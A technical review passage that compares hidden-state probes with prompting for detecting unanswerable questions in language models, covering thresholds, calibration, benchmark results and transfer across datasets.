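Even a well-calibrated probability depends on the score it is computed from. If the classes in the two-dimensional example are normal and equally common, perfect Platt scaling of the plain difference-of-means score gives the new question a 55% chance of being unanswerable, while scaling the corrected score gives 28%. Each probability is correct as an average over all questions with the same score, but the corrected score is more informative because it uses the second coordinate more effectively.

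If the balance of classes changes and nothing else does, a simple adjustment is enough. Suppose the researcher calibrated the probabilities on balanced data, and a share $\pi$ of questions in use is unanswerable. The adjusted log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When 10% of questions are unanswerable, the second term is −2.20, so the original probability must exceed 0.9 for a question to be more likely unanswerable than answerable.

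The threshold can also depend on the costs of errors. Kamiński's team derived one for conversations in which the model can ask a clarifying question instead of answering. Their formula follows if a successful outcome is worth 1, each extra exchange costs $\kappa$, and asking when the user has already supplied enough information costs a further $\lambda$ (not the penalty strength from logistic regression). If $p$ is the probability that information is missing and $a$ is the model's accuracy when nothing is missing, then asking is worth $1 - \kappa - \lambda(1-p)$ and answering is worth $a(1-p)$. The two are equal at

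$$p = \frac{\kappa + \lambda - 1 + a}{a + \lambda}$$

They set $\kappa$ to 0.1 and $\lambda$ to 0.7. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 then has a threshold of 0.4, so it should ask even when the probability that something is missing is somewhat below 0.5.

### Thresholds from unlabelled examples

Scores can shift so much on a new dataset that the old threshold no longer works, and labels for the new data may not exist. In its transfer tests, *You Only Pass Once* kept the direction from the original dataset and set the threshold at the median score of unlabelled questions from the new one. Half of those questions then fall above the threshold, whatever the scale of the scores.

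Using the median score as the threshold works when exactly half of the questions are unanswerable, as in their test sets. The number of flagged questions then equals the number of unanswerable ones, so there are as many misses as false alarms. For the ten questions above, the median is 0.585. This threshold gives one false alarm and one miss, the same result as the corner rule.

Unless half the questions are unanswerable, setting the threshold at the median score causes errors even if the probe ranks every question perfectly. If 20 of 100 questions are unanswerable, this threshold flags 50, and at least 30 of those flags are wrong. If 80 are unanswerable, it misses at least 30. In either case, a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of only 0.70.

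If the researcher knows the share of unanswerable questions, setting the threshold at the matching percentile avoids this problem. One benchmark in *You Only Pass Once* presents each item in four versions, one of which lacks the necessary information. On this benchmark, a high score means that the context is sufficient, so the system abstains on the lowest 25% of scores. Small errors in the assumed share had little effect on accuracy. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 0.758, 0.753 and 0.745 when the system abstained on the lowest 20%, 25% and 30%. In deployment, however, the share is usually unknown, and estimating it requires at least some labelled questions.

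## Probe accuracy compared with asking the model

Unlike a prompt, a probe needs labelled examples and access to hidden states, so it is worth building only if it detects unanswerable questions better than asking the model does. Researchers have compared probes with all three kinds of prompt described earlier: the plain prompt, the abstain prompt, and the prompt that asks whether the passage contains enough information.

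A researcher can compare a probe with a plain prompt to show that hidden states contain information missing from the model's replies. But showing that the probe is the better detector requires comparing it with the best prompt available, because a plain prompt gives the model no reason to abstain.

### A one-sentence hint in three older models

Slobodkin and colleagues tested a plain prompt and an abstain prompt on three models and three datasets, with 3,266 to 11,873 test questions per dataset. They scored both the replies and the probes by F1 for the unanswerable class, shown in the table as percentages. The probes in the table read hidden states from the plain prompt. The last column gives the F1 of flagging every question as unanswerable, calculated from the number of questions in each class.

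| Dataset | Model | Plain prompt | Abstain prompt | Probe | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-T5 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 66.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | OPT-IML | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-T5 | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-UL2 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 81.6 |
| Natural Questions | OPT-IML | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
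| MuSiQue | Flan-T5 | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 57.4 |
| MuSiQue | Flan-UL2 | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 57.4 |
| MuSiQue | OPT-IML | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, the models rarely abstained. Flan-T5's score of 5.7 on Natural Questions means it abstained on only about 3% of the unanswerable questions. The probe scored 86.1 on the same dataset, so the hidden states contained information that the replies did not. But adding one sentence to the prompt raised the replies' score to 85.6.

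The abstain prompt did better than the probe on SQuAD 2.0 for all three models, by 1.6 to 2.6 points, but the probe did better on Natural Questions, by 0.2 to 3.4 points, and on MuSiQue, by 2.8 to 21.4. Slobodkin and colleagues suggest that models have mostly trained on questions like those in SQuAD, and so have more trouble with the search queries in Natural Questions and the multi-step questions in MuSiQue. If so, probes help most on questions where the model has had little training in abstaining.

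Beam search keeps several candidate replies and returns the most probable one, so the researchers also looked for abstentions among the candidates it did not return. With three candidates and the plain prompt, Flan-UL2 scored 50.1 on SQuAD 2.0. The score rose to 65.4 when an abstention in any of the three counted. Some of the missing information is therefore available from the model's outputs, without access to its hidden states, though the probe's score of 90.4 is still much higher.

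### Comparing the scores with a trivial rule

All nine plain-prompt scores are below the baseline of flagging every question as unanswerable, and so is OPT-IML's score of 54.1 with the abstain prompt on MuSiQue. On Natural Questions, where 69% of the test questions are unanswerable, the best probe beats that baseline by only 5.7 points.

However, a low F1 does not show that a method fails to separate the classes, because the score also depends on how often the method abstains. The other results of Slobodkin and colleagues make it possible to separate the two. They report that 47.7% of OPT-IML's replies on MuSiQue exactly matched the expected reply, and that 52.0% did on the answerable questions alone. For an unanswerable question, the expected reply is an abstention, so the recall is

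$$\frac{0.477 \times 3266 - 0.520 \times 1950}{1316} = 0.41$$

Together with the F1, this implies that the model abstained on 41% of the unanswerable questions and about 8% of the answerable ones. It separated the classes fairly well but abstained too rarely to get a high F1. The probe was trained on equal numbers of both classes, which would make it flag questions more readily.

By a rough calculation, making the model abstain more readily could raise its F1 from 54 to about 69. This assumes that the model's tendency to abstain follows a normal distribution with the same spread for answerable and unanswerable questions. On that assumption, about two thirds of the probe's 21-point lead would come from how often each method flags a question, and the rest from the probe's better separation of the two classes.

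By the same arithmetic, Flan-T5's abstain prompt was more useful on Natural Questions than its F1 suggests. The model abstained on 81% of the unanswerable questions and 18% of the answerable ones, so it was right on 81% of all questions. Flagging every question as unanswerable would be right on 69% and would block every answerable question, yet its F1 would be only four points lower.

The abstain prompt also made the models less accurate on answerable questions, which the table does not show. The share of exactly correct replies to these questions fell by about 7% on average, relative to the plain prompt. OPT-IML had the largest drop, from 66.1% to 53.9% on Natural Questions. A probe does not change the replies, but a system that withholds answers to questions the probe flags will also withhold some correct ones.

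### Llama 3 and Gemma 3

Lavi and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B, on four datasets. Each test set had 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions. They measured performance by macro-averaged F1, which is high only when a method does well on both classes. A rule that flags every question would score 33 on these balanced test sets.

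They tested logistic regression, which they call the classifier, and the difference-of-means direction. When each method was fitted and tested on the same dataset, both did better than either prompt:

| Method and dataset | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, average | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Direction, average | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Direction, SQuAD 2.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| Direction, RepLiQA | 96.4 | 89.1 |
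| Direction, Natural Questions | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Direction, MuSiQue | 77.2 | 75.9 |

The classifier detected 87.0% of unanswerable questions on Llama 3 and 86.4% on Gemma 3, compared with 83.6% and 81.9% for the direction. Both methods use hidden states from the abstain prompt, so different instructions can't explain why they outperform the model's replies to that prompt.

The classifier still had an advantage over the prompts because it learned from 2,000 labelled examples per dataset, whereas the abstain prompt included none. The researchers also used a single wording, which told the model to check first whether the passage could answer the question, and another wording might have done better.

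### Asking only whether the passage is sufficient

An abstain prompt gives the model two tasks, judging the passage and answering the question. *You Only Pass Once* tests the judgement alone, using the prompt that asks for a 1 if the passage is sufficient and a 2 if it isn't. The model's answer is whichever digit it gives the higher probability. The paper compares this answer with the result of projecting the hidden state at the last token of the same prompt onto a direction.

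They also trained two other systems to choose the right digit. One is the editing network, which changes the model's hidden states. The other uses LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additions to the model's weights, so the model is no longer frozen. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 balanced test questions per dataset, with each trained system tested on the dataset it learned from:

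| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | MuSiQue, shorter version | MuSiQue, full version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.589 | 0.535 | 0.713 |
| Direction | 0.856 | 0.952 | 0.793 | 0.700 | 0.825 |
| Editing network | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.842 |
| LoRA | 0.892 | 0.997 | 0.942 | 0.816 | 0.912 |

Asking the model was exactly as accurate as the direction on SQuAD 2.0, but less accurate on the other three datasets. On the full version of MuSiQue, asking had an accuracy close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the direction reached 0.700. As in the older models, the probe's advantage was large on multi-step questions and absent on SQuAD 2.0.

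The threshold may explain part of this advantage. The researchers set the direction's threshold at the median score, which suits these balanced test sets, but did not make a similar adjustment to the model's choice between 1 and 2. The model's accuracy of 0.589 could mean that its preference for one digit hardly differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, or that the preference differs clearly but the model still chooses 1 for almost every question. For example, a model that chose 2 for 18% of the unanswerable questions and for none of the answerable ones would have an accuracy of 0.59.

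Two further results show what happens when a prompt gets its own threshold. In one, the researchers used the difference between the model's scores for the two digits and set the threshold at the median. They combined the resulting flags with the model's own abstentions and measured how often the system answered correctly or rightly declined. On RepLiQA, this share was 0.748 with the adjusted prompt and 0.805 with the direction, so the direction kept a lead. On the other three datasets, the two were within 0.004 of each other. (The measure reveals little about MuSiQue, where the model answers few questions correctly anyway.)

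The other result comes from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice dataset in which the model picks the more plausible continuation of a text. The researchers replaced the context with unrelated text in a quarter of the items and added a "cannot answer" option. Accuracy was 0.702 when they took the model's most probable reply. It rose to 0.784, without any training, when they instead counted the model as declining on the quarter of items where it gave "cannot answer" the highest probability.-Comparing a prompt with a probe can therefore make the prompt look considerably worse than it is if only the probe gets a suitable threshold.

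LoRA had the highest accuracy on all four datasets. On the shorter version of MuSiQue it scored 0.942, compared with 0.793 for the direction. Training the model is therefore more accurate than reading a fixed direction when labelled data from the target dataset is available and changing the model is acceptable. Some of the gain may come from quirks of each dataset, because LoRA lost far more accuracy than the direction on datasets it was not trained on. Logistic regression might also have narrowed the gap, since it beat the direction in the experiments of Lavi and colleagues.

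### Sixteen models and three labels

Huq and colleagues compared probes with prompts on the widest range of models, from 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Their probe, which they call a router, is a logistic regression on one layer's activations, recorded with a plain prompt. Random guessing among their three labels gives an accuracy of 0.33.

The comparison used four prompts that told the model what to do when the documents were insufficient or contradictory. One told the model to use only the documents, one added a hint about possible problems, one framed the documents as opinions, and one asked for step-by-step reasoning.

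The router's accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. In 10 of the 16 models, the best of the four prompts scored 0.36 or less. The other six did better:

| Model | Weakest of four prompts | Best of four prompts | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
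| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Phi-mini-MoE-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Many of the scores near 0.33 come from models that could not follow the instruction. Huq and colleagues list five of the 16 as base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and four others have about a billion parameters or fewer. A model that always answers gets one third of the items right whatever its hidden states contain. On Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, the router scores 0.82 and the best prompt 0.34, which shows that the hidden states contain information about answerability. But few people would ask a base model to follow such an instruction, so this isn't a realistic choice between two detectors.

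Some larger models had the opposite problem and refused too often. Averaged over the four prompts, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct recognised 97% of the items with insufficient documents, slightly more than the router's 93%. But it handled only 41% of the items with sufficient documents correctly, compared with 86% for the router. Judged only by recall on insufficient documents, the prompts would look better than the router.

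The prompts came closest on gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the study, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it replies. The best prompt matched the router at 0.82. Most of the difference between the average prompt and the router came from conflicting documents:

| Documents | Average of four prompts | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Insufficient | 0.94 | 0.93 |
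| Conflicting | 0.58 | 0.84 |

On the two types of item that correspond to answerable and unanswerable questions, even the average prompt was within three points of the router. The router's advantage in this model came mainly from detecting contradictions, which is a different task.

### How scoring can understate prompts

To compare a model's replies with a probe's numeric output, researchers must first classify each reply as an answer or an abstention. Slobodkin and colleagues compiled their list of abstention phrases after looking at the models' replies, which reduces the risk of missing common ones. The list would still miss a reply such as "The passage only says what came before Early Gothic."

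Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, and the classes are balanced. Its true F1 for the unanswerable class is 0.84. If the list misses a quarter of the abstentions, the measured rates fall to 60% and 7.5%, and the F1 falls to 0.72. The list probably misses more abstentions with plain prompts, because an abstain prompt tells the model which word to use.

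Matching can also count too many abstentions. *You Only Pass Once* counts any reply that contains "unanswerable" as an abstention, which would include "This might look unanswerable, but the answer is Early Gothic."

Using a language model to classify the replies avoids some of these mistakes. Lavi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and checked 50 of its decisions by hand, half of them on abstentions. All 50 were correct, but a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%.

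Limiting the length of replies can cause similar errors. Huq and colleagues allowed most models 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and searched the replies for strings that signalled a refusal or conflict. One of their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 64 tokens may not be enough to work through five documents and reach a verdict. A reply that ends before the verdict may not contain a refusal for the search to find.

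gpt-oss-20b had a limit of 1,024 tokens and was also the model on which prompts did best. The higher limit may have helped, but this model's training also differs from that of the others, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Even with the short limit, the step-by-step prompt was the best of the four for OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, at 0.67. Rerunning the instruction-tuned models with a longer limit would show how much the short limit reduced their accuracy.

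### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should have access to the same labels. The probes in these four studies were trained on about 450 to 5,000 labelled examples, which teach a probe the conventions of a dataset as well as the general task. For example, a probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 can learn that questions with false premises count as unanswerable, while a model given only a short instruction has to infer this. A prompt could explain such conventions or illustrate them with examples. Fine-tuning the model with LoRA on all the labels would separate the benefit of having labels from the benefit of reading hidden states.

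Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always help. Slobodkin and colleagues tried prompts with two worked examples, one with an unanswerable question. This hardly changed Flan-T5's results with the abstain prompt, but it lowered OPT-IML's F1 on MuSiQue from 54.1 to 27.5. Researchers therefore need to test examples on validation data, just as they test layers for a probe.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. Slobodkin and colleagues tested three versions of the abstain prompt on 400 questions per dataset, telling the model to reply "unanswerable", "IDK" or "N/A" when information was missing. The "IDK" version gave the lowest share of exactly correct replies for every model and dataset. For Flan-T5 on SQuAD 2.0, 60.5% of replies were exactly correct with "IDK", compared with 85.0% with "unanswerable". Slobodkin and colleagues chose versions by the overall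 quality of the replies, and might have chosen differently based on detection. In Huq and colleagues' results, changing only the wording raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 0.61 to 0.82. Picking the best prompt on the test set would inflate its score, just as picking the best layer there inflates a probe's score.

Writing out its reasoning helps a model most on questions that take several steps. A model that must reply with a single digit has to decide whether the question is answerable while processing the prompt. If it could write first, it could look for each fact separately and notice which one was missing, which might raise the low scores for asking on MuSiQue. A probe at the last prompt token also reads the hidden state before any written reasoning, so a reasoning model's reply uses more computation than the probe's score. A comparison could report the number of generated tokens alongside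 accuracy, or add a second probe that reads the hidden state after the reasoning.

The two methods should also be compared at the same false-alarm rate. The model's replies give only one combination of recall and false alarms, but the researcher can adjust the probe's threshold until it flags the same share of answerable questions as the model declines, and then compare recall. For OPT-IML on MuSiQue, this would mean comparing the probe's recall when it flags 8% of answerable questions with the model's recall of 41%. If the model's token probabilities are available, the researcher can rank questions by the difference between the model's scores for "1" and "2" and compare AUROCs directly.

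None of the four studies meets all these conditions. Their results are strong evidence that hidden states contain information about answerability that plain replies leave out. There is weaker evidence, mainly from multi-step questions and RepLiQA, that probes detect unanswerable questions better than well-designed prompts do.

### Closed models

Outsiders cannot probe closed models because the companies that run them provide replies and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states. A developer can probe its own models, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows for other tasks, but independent researchers need models with public weights.

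The largest model in the four studies has 32 billion parameters, and only one model writes out its reasoning. The strongest current models follow instructions better than the small and base models on which prompts scored near chance. The gap between 0.34 and 0.82 on Llama-3.2-3B is therefore weak evidence of how a probe would compare with a prompt in a frontier model. The tie on gpt-oss-20b suggests that the gap could be small when a model can reason, but this is a single result.

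Researchers without access to a closed model's activations can still measure how often it abstains on minimal pairs. They can also compare its replies with the predictions of a probe on an open model given the same passages and questions, because the answerability label doesn't depend on the model. This comparison would show which is the better detector, but not what the closed model's hidden states contain.

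## Transfer to other datasets, kinds of question and conversations

In the comparisons with prompting, researchers trained and tested each probe on the same dataset. A deployed system handles unlabelled questions and documents, so its probe must work on data that differs from its training set. Results on this kind of transfer seem to conflict. In one study, a trained classifier lost almost a third of its recall on a new dataset, while in another, a fixed direction lost two or three percentage points.

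### Conflicting results on passage datasets

In an early test, Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions or MuSiQue and tested it on the other two. F1 for the unanswerable class fell, but it stayed well above the scores of classifiers trained on the initial embeddings. They concluded that the probes largely detect answerability itself, not shallow features of one dataset. But the embedding classifiers did worse than simply flagging every question as unanswerable, so a probe that flagged everything on a new dataset would also beat them.

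Lavi and colleagues found that logistic regression lost an average of 30.2% of its recall for unanswerable questions on new datasets, compared with 7.4% for the difference-of-means direction. Measured by macro-averaged F1, the direction also transferred better to SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, but logistic regression was ahead by 8.4 to 12.2 points on MuSiQue.

Systems with many more trained parameters show a similar gap. In *You Only Pass Once*, the direction's average accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell only from 0.825 to 0.802 on new datasets. The editing network lost 16.4 points and LoRA lost 22.2, so both did worse than the unmodified model, which scored 0.713 when asked whether the passage was sufficient. LoRA trained on RepLiQA scored 0.997 on that dataset but only 0.694 on SQuAD 2.0, where the unmodified model scored 0.856 when asked. Across four models, the direction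 lost 2.1 to 3.4 points and the trained systems lost 13.5 to 24.6.

Heindrich and colleagues tested a wider range of material. They trained linear probes and single sparse autoencoder features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD 2.0, and repeated this with BoolQ_3L. Besides these two datasets, they tested on:

- IDK, a set of 484 questions in the style of SQuAD 2.0, such as "Where was the arrest?" for a passage that mentions an arrest but no place
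- 2,000 generated equations, some with an undefined variable (for example, the text gives values for n and u and asks for n × t)
- their 600 questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people.

Ten linear probes, each trained on a different random sample, all did well on SQuAD 2.0, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly. The autoencoder features were no more reliable. A few of the best features from SQuAD 2.0 matched the linear probe on IDK, but they did badly on BoolQ_3L. Every dataset had some feature with an accuracy above 0.8, but searching on SQuAD 2.0 often failed to find these features.

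More recent results look better. Kamiński and colleagues applied their logistic regression probes to new datasets without adjusting anything. In six current models, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 from SQuAD 2.0 to MuSiQue and 0.77 to 0.90 in the other direction. Lavi's team had seen large losses with the same type of classifier, perhaps partly because they measured recall and F1, which, unlike AUROC, depend on a threshold.

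### Scores that shift while the ranking holds

Suppose a new dataset raises every question's score, perhaps because its passages are longer. In the earlier ten-question AUROC example, adding 0.5 to every score leaves the AUROC at 0.88 because the ranking doesn't change. But a threshold of 0.5 now flags all ten questions, so accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Raising the threshold by the same amount as the scores would restore the accuracy.

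Kamiński's team tested a probe on kinds of question it was not trained on, keeping its calibrated threshold of 0.5. Half of the questions in each dataset were unanswerable, but in Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.1 8B the probe flagged 94% to 99% of the math problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Its ranking of questions within a dataset was still better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

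The same effect could explain some of the variation that Heindrich's team found. Their ten linear probes pointed in very similar directions, so they probably ranked new questions similarly. Small differences in direction or offset can still change accuracy a lot if many scores lie near the threshold. This is a guess, because the team reported accuracy but not AUROC.

Lavi's team tested the explanation directly. They kept each direction fixed and chose a new threshold on 800 labelled examples from the new dataset. Between SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, this changed macro-averaged F1 by at most about five points. Transfers to or from MuSiQue changed much more. The scores below are averages of their F1 scores for the two classes, with the original threshold first and the new one second:

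| Direction from | Tested on | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 48.7 → 77.0 | 53.5 → 77.5 |
| RepLiQA | MuSiQue | 52.4 → 75.3 | 51.4 → 71.3 |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 57.2 → 57.9 | 68.8 → 74.2 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 51.0 → 82.5 | 67.3 → 72.5 |
| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 65.0 → 90.9 | 78.2 → 85.6 |
| MuSiQue | Natural Questions | 57.4 → 77.0 | 78.5 → 78.9 |

On Llama 3, the SQuAD 2.0 direction with its new threshold does about as well on MuSiQue as MuSiQue's own direction, which scores 77.2. With the original thresholds, the SQuAD 2.0 direction flagged 98% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but also 84% of the answerable ones. The MuSiQue direction flagged only 19% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and almost none of the answerable ones. MuSiQue questions therefore seem to score higher than SQuAD 2.0 questions regardless of their label, perhaps because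 they take several steps to answer.

Recall alone is a poor measure of transfer. The SQuAD 2.0 direction had higher recall on MuSiQue (98%) than on SQuAD 2.0 itself (80%), even though it barely distinguished the classes on MuSiQue at the threshold used.

Lavi's team reset the threshold for the direction but not for the logistic regression classifier. With the original thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 7 of the 12 transfers on each model. With new thresholds, the direction was ahead in 11 on Llama 3 and 10 on Gemma 3, but it now had labels from the target dataset and the classifier did not. Resetting the classifier's threshold on the same 800 examples would show how much of its 30.2% loss came from ranking rather than from its threshold.

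The direction from Natural Questions is also puzzling because the new threshold barely improved its results on MuSiQue with Llama 3. The rule should pick the threshold whose error rates are closest to perfect detection, but the reported rates are 0.71 away, which random scores could match. Yet Lavi's team plotted the scores along this direction and described the classes as clearly separated. The new threshold may therefore still be wrong for this pair of datasets, and an AUROC would show whether it is.

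*You Only Pass Once* makes a similarly uneven comparison. It reset the direction's threshold to the median score on each dataset, while the editing network and LoRA still output whichever digit had the higher probability.

In a separate experiment in the paper, the researchers attribute most of the transfer loss to the decision rule. They trained an editing network on MuSiQue to choose between two answers and "cannot answer", then tested it on two multiple-choice datasets in which a quarter of the items lacked the necessary context. Abstaining on the quarter of items with the highest "cannot answer" probability raised accuracy from 0.682 to 0.744 on HellaSwag and from 0.733 to 0.810 on αNLI, which asks for the more likely explanation of two observations.

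### Losses that no threshold can repair

Some of the loss occurs because the probes rank questions less accurately on a new dataset. Kamiński's probes had average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 within datasets, but 0.77 to 0.90 when transferred between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold on balanced data would give about 89% accuracy for an AUROC of 0.96, but only 70% to 82% for the transferred probes. In Lavi's results on Gemma 3, the MuSiQue direction with a new threshold scores 72.5 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 84.2 for SQuAD 2.0's own direction.

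*You Only Pass Once* also reports AUROCs for difference-of-means directions at two model sizes. Each row gives the dataset that the direction comes from, and each column gives the test dataset:

| Direction from | SQuAD 2.0, 1.5B | RepLiQA, 1.5B | MuSiQue, 1.5B | SQuAD 2.0, 7B | RepLiQA, 7B | MuSiQue, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.863 | 0.941 | 0.817 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 0.815 |
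| RepLiQA | 0.552 | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.913 | 0.988 | 0.830 |
| MuSiQue | 0.865 | 0.949 | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.969 | 0.850 |

In the larger model, every transferred direction scores within 0.035 of the test dataset's own direction. Scores are lowest on MuSiQue, mostly because it is harder; even its own direction reaches only 0.850. In the smaller model, the RepLiQA direction is almost perfect on RepLiQA but close to chance on SQuAD 2.0, so a high score on the original dataset does not guarantee transfer. The direction may depend on something specific to RepLiQA's documents or questions.

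Transfer can also fail because of the choice of layer. The researchers used the full version of MuSiQue to choose the layer and direction for a system that declines when the score indicates missing information. For the 3B model, this gave layer 34 of 36, and on RepLiQA the system answered correctly or rightly declined on 56.7% of questions, compared with 60.2% for the model without the direction. The same procedure gave middle layers for the other two models and raised this share by 27 points for the 1.5B model and 12 points for the 7B model.

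Logistic regression has an extra reason to lose accuracy on new data. The coordinates it relies on, which vary little within each class, may vary more in another dataset. If the hidden states in each class are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, and $v$ is the difference between the class means, a probe with weights $w$ has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot v}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

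where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the two coordinates had variances of 4 and 0.25. Suppose that the second coordinate has a variance of 4 in a new dataset and nothing else changes:

| Weights | AUROC, original dataset | AUROC, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (2, 1) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Corrected for spread, (0.5, 4) | 0.94 | 0.67 |

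The corrected weights perform better on the original dataset and worse on the new one, whatever the threshold. Real hidden states may behave differently, but this pattern matches the reversal Lavi's team found between the classifier and the direction.

The fairest available comparison suggests that the direction's real advantage over a small neural network is modest. *You Only Pass Once* fitted both on the same three datasets, tested them on a fourth, and set the thresholds without using the fourth dataset's labels. The share of questions answered correctly or rightly declined was 0.827 for the direction and 0.797 for the network on SQuAD 2.0, 0.721 and 0.687 on RepLiQA, and 0.625 for both on the shorter version of MuSiQue. As before, this measure may understate differences in detection.

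### Math problems, open questions and false premises

Kamiński's team also tested transfer to other kinds of unanswerable question. For math problems with missing information, they used SUM, which contains pairs of problems that differ by a small edit, and UMWP, a set of word problems. For questions that nobody can answer, they used SelfAware and KUQ, which covers topics such as the future and unsolved problems.

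Probes transferred well between the two math datasets, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97. Transfer between math and SQuAD 2.0 depended heavily on the layer, with AUROCs as low as 0.38 at the layer chosen using six datasets. Between math and MuSiQue, AUROCs at that layer ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. An AUROC of 0.17 means the probe usually ranks the two classes in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give 0.83, but a researcher needs labels from the new dataset to know that the scores should be reversed.

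Transfer to Heindrich's equations also depended on the layer. The linear probe and several autoencoder features from SQuAD 2.0 did well on the equations at layer 31 of Gemma 2, but considerably worse at layer 20.

Training on several kinds of question can help probes transfer. Kamiński's team trained probes on the math problems and SelfAware together and tested them on SQuAD 2.0. AUROC reached 0.94 in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The team chose the best layer using the test data, so this is an upper bound, but it shows that both models have a layer where a probe trained without passages can rank questions about passages well by answerability.

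Probes trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware itself but barely transferred to math, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. The wording of the questions could explain this. SelfAware's answerable questions come from trivia-style datasets and its unanswerable ones from other sources, and a classifier that uses only word counts has an AUROC of 0.94. KUQ has the same problem, and word-count classifiers transfer between the two datasets with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91. A probe could learn the style of philosophical questions, which wouldn't help it with math.

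The table shows the AUROC on SUM for probes trained on SelfAware, before and after removing from the hidden states the information that word counts can predict. It also gives results for KUQ at the two common layers described earlier, chosen using four or six datasets.

| Model | SelfAware, original | SelfAware, word information removed | KUQ, four-dataset layer | KUQ, six-dataset layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
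| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Removing word information improves transfer in every model and raises the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of them. Much of the original failure in those three models therefore came from the wording of SelfAware's questions.

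Lavi's team tested whether their original directions transferred from passages to SelfAware. Resetting the thresholds on SelfAware raised F1 from 46.0–56.7 to 71.3–78.7. The directions were not fitted to SelfAware's questions, so they could not have been fitted to its wording through the labels. Still, trivia and philosophical questions differ in many ways, any of which could affect the score.

The same directions did worse on CREPE, a set of forum questions that includes false presuppositions. F1 was 35.6 to 46.0 with the original thresholds and 59.1 to 61.9 with new ones. The SQuAD 2.0 direction did best, which makes sense because SQuAD 2.0 includes some false premises, but it led by less than a point. The researchers do not specify whether F1 is macro-averaged or covers only the unanswerable class. On balanced data, the scores with new thresholds are somewhat better than guessing if F1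 is macro-averaged. If it covers only the unanswerable class, flagging every question would score higher, at 67.

### One shared direction or several

A probe for one kind of unanswerability should transfer well to other kinds if the model represents them all along one direction, and poorly if it represents them along separate directions. Kamiński's team decided in advance to count a model as having separate representations if the average AUROC on new datasets was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met this criterion, although two of those four were close to the boundary. All six met it when the team chose each probe's layer using only its training dataset.

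This rule averages over all the transfers, including those between the two math datasets, so it cannot show which kinds of question are separate. The team also compared the angles between difference-of-means directions. In all six models, the direction for questions that nobody can answer was 5 to 16 degrees farther from the math and passage directions than those were from each other. Sampling noise alone does not explain how far apart the directions were overall, since directions from two halves of the same dataset were only 14 to 29 degrees apart.

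But the result depends on the method of measuring angles. After Kamiński's team rescaled the hidden states to account for their spread, the extra distance was no longer significant in any model, and three models showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Replacing SQuAD 2.0 with MuSiQue also reversed the original result in both Gemma models. The team concluded that the question is unresolved because the angles and the transfer scores both change with the layer, the dataset and the treatment of wording.

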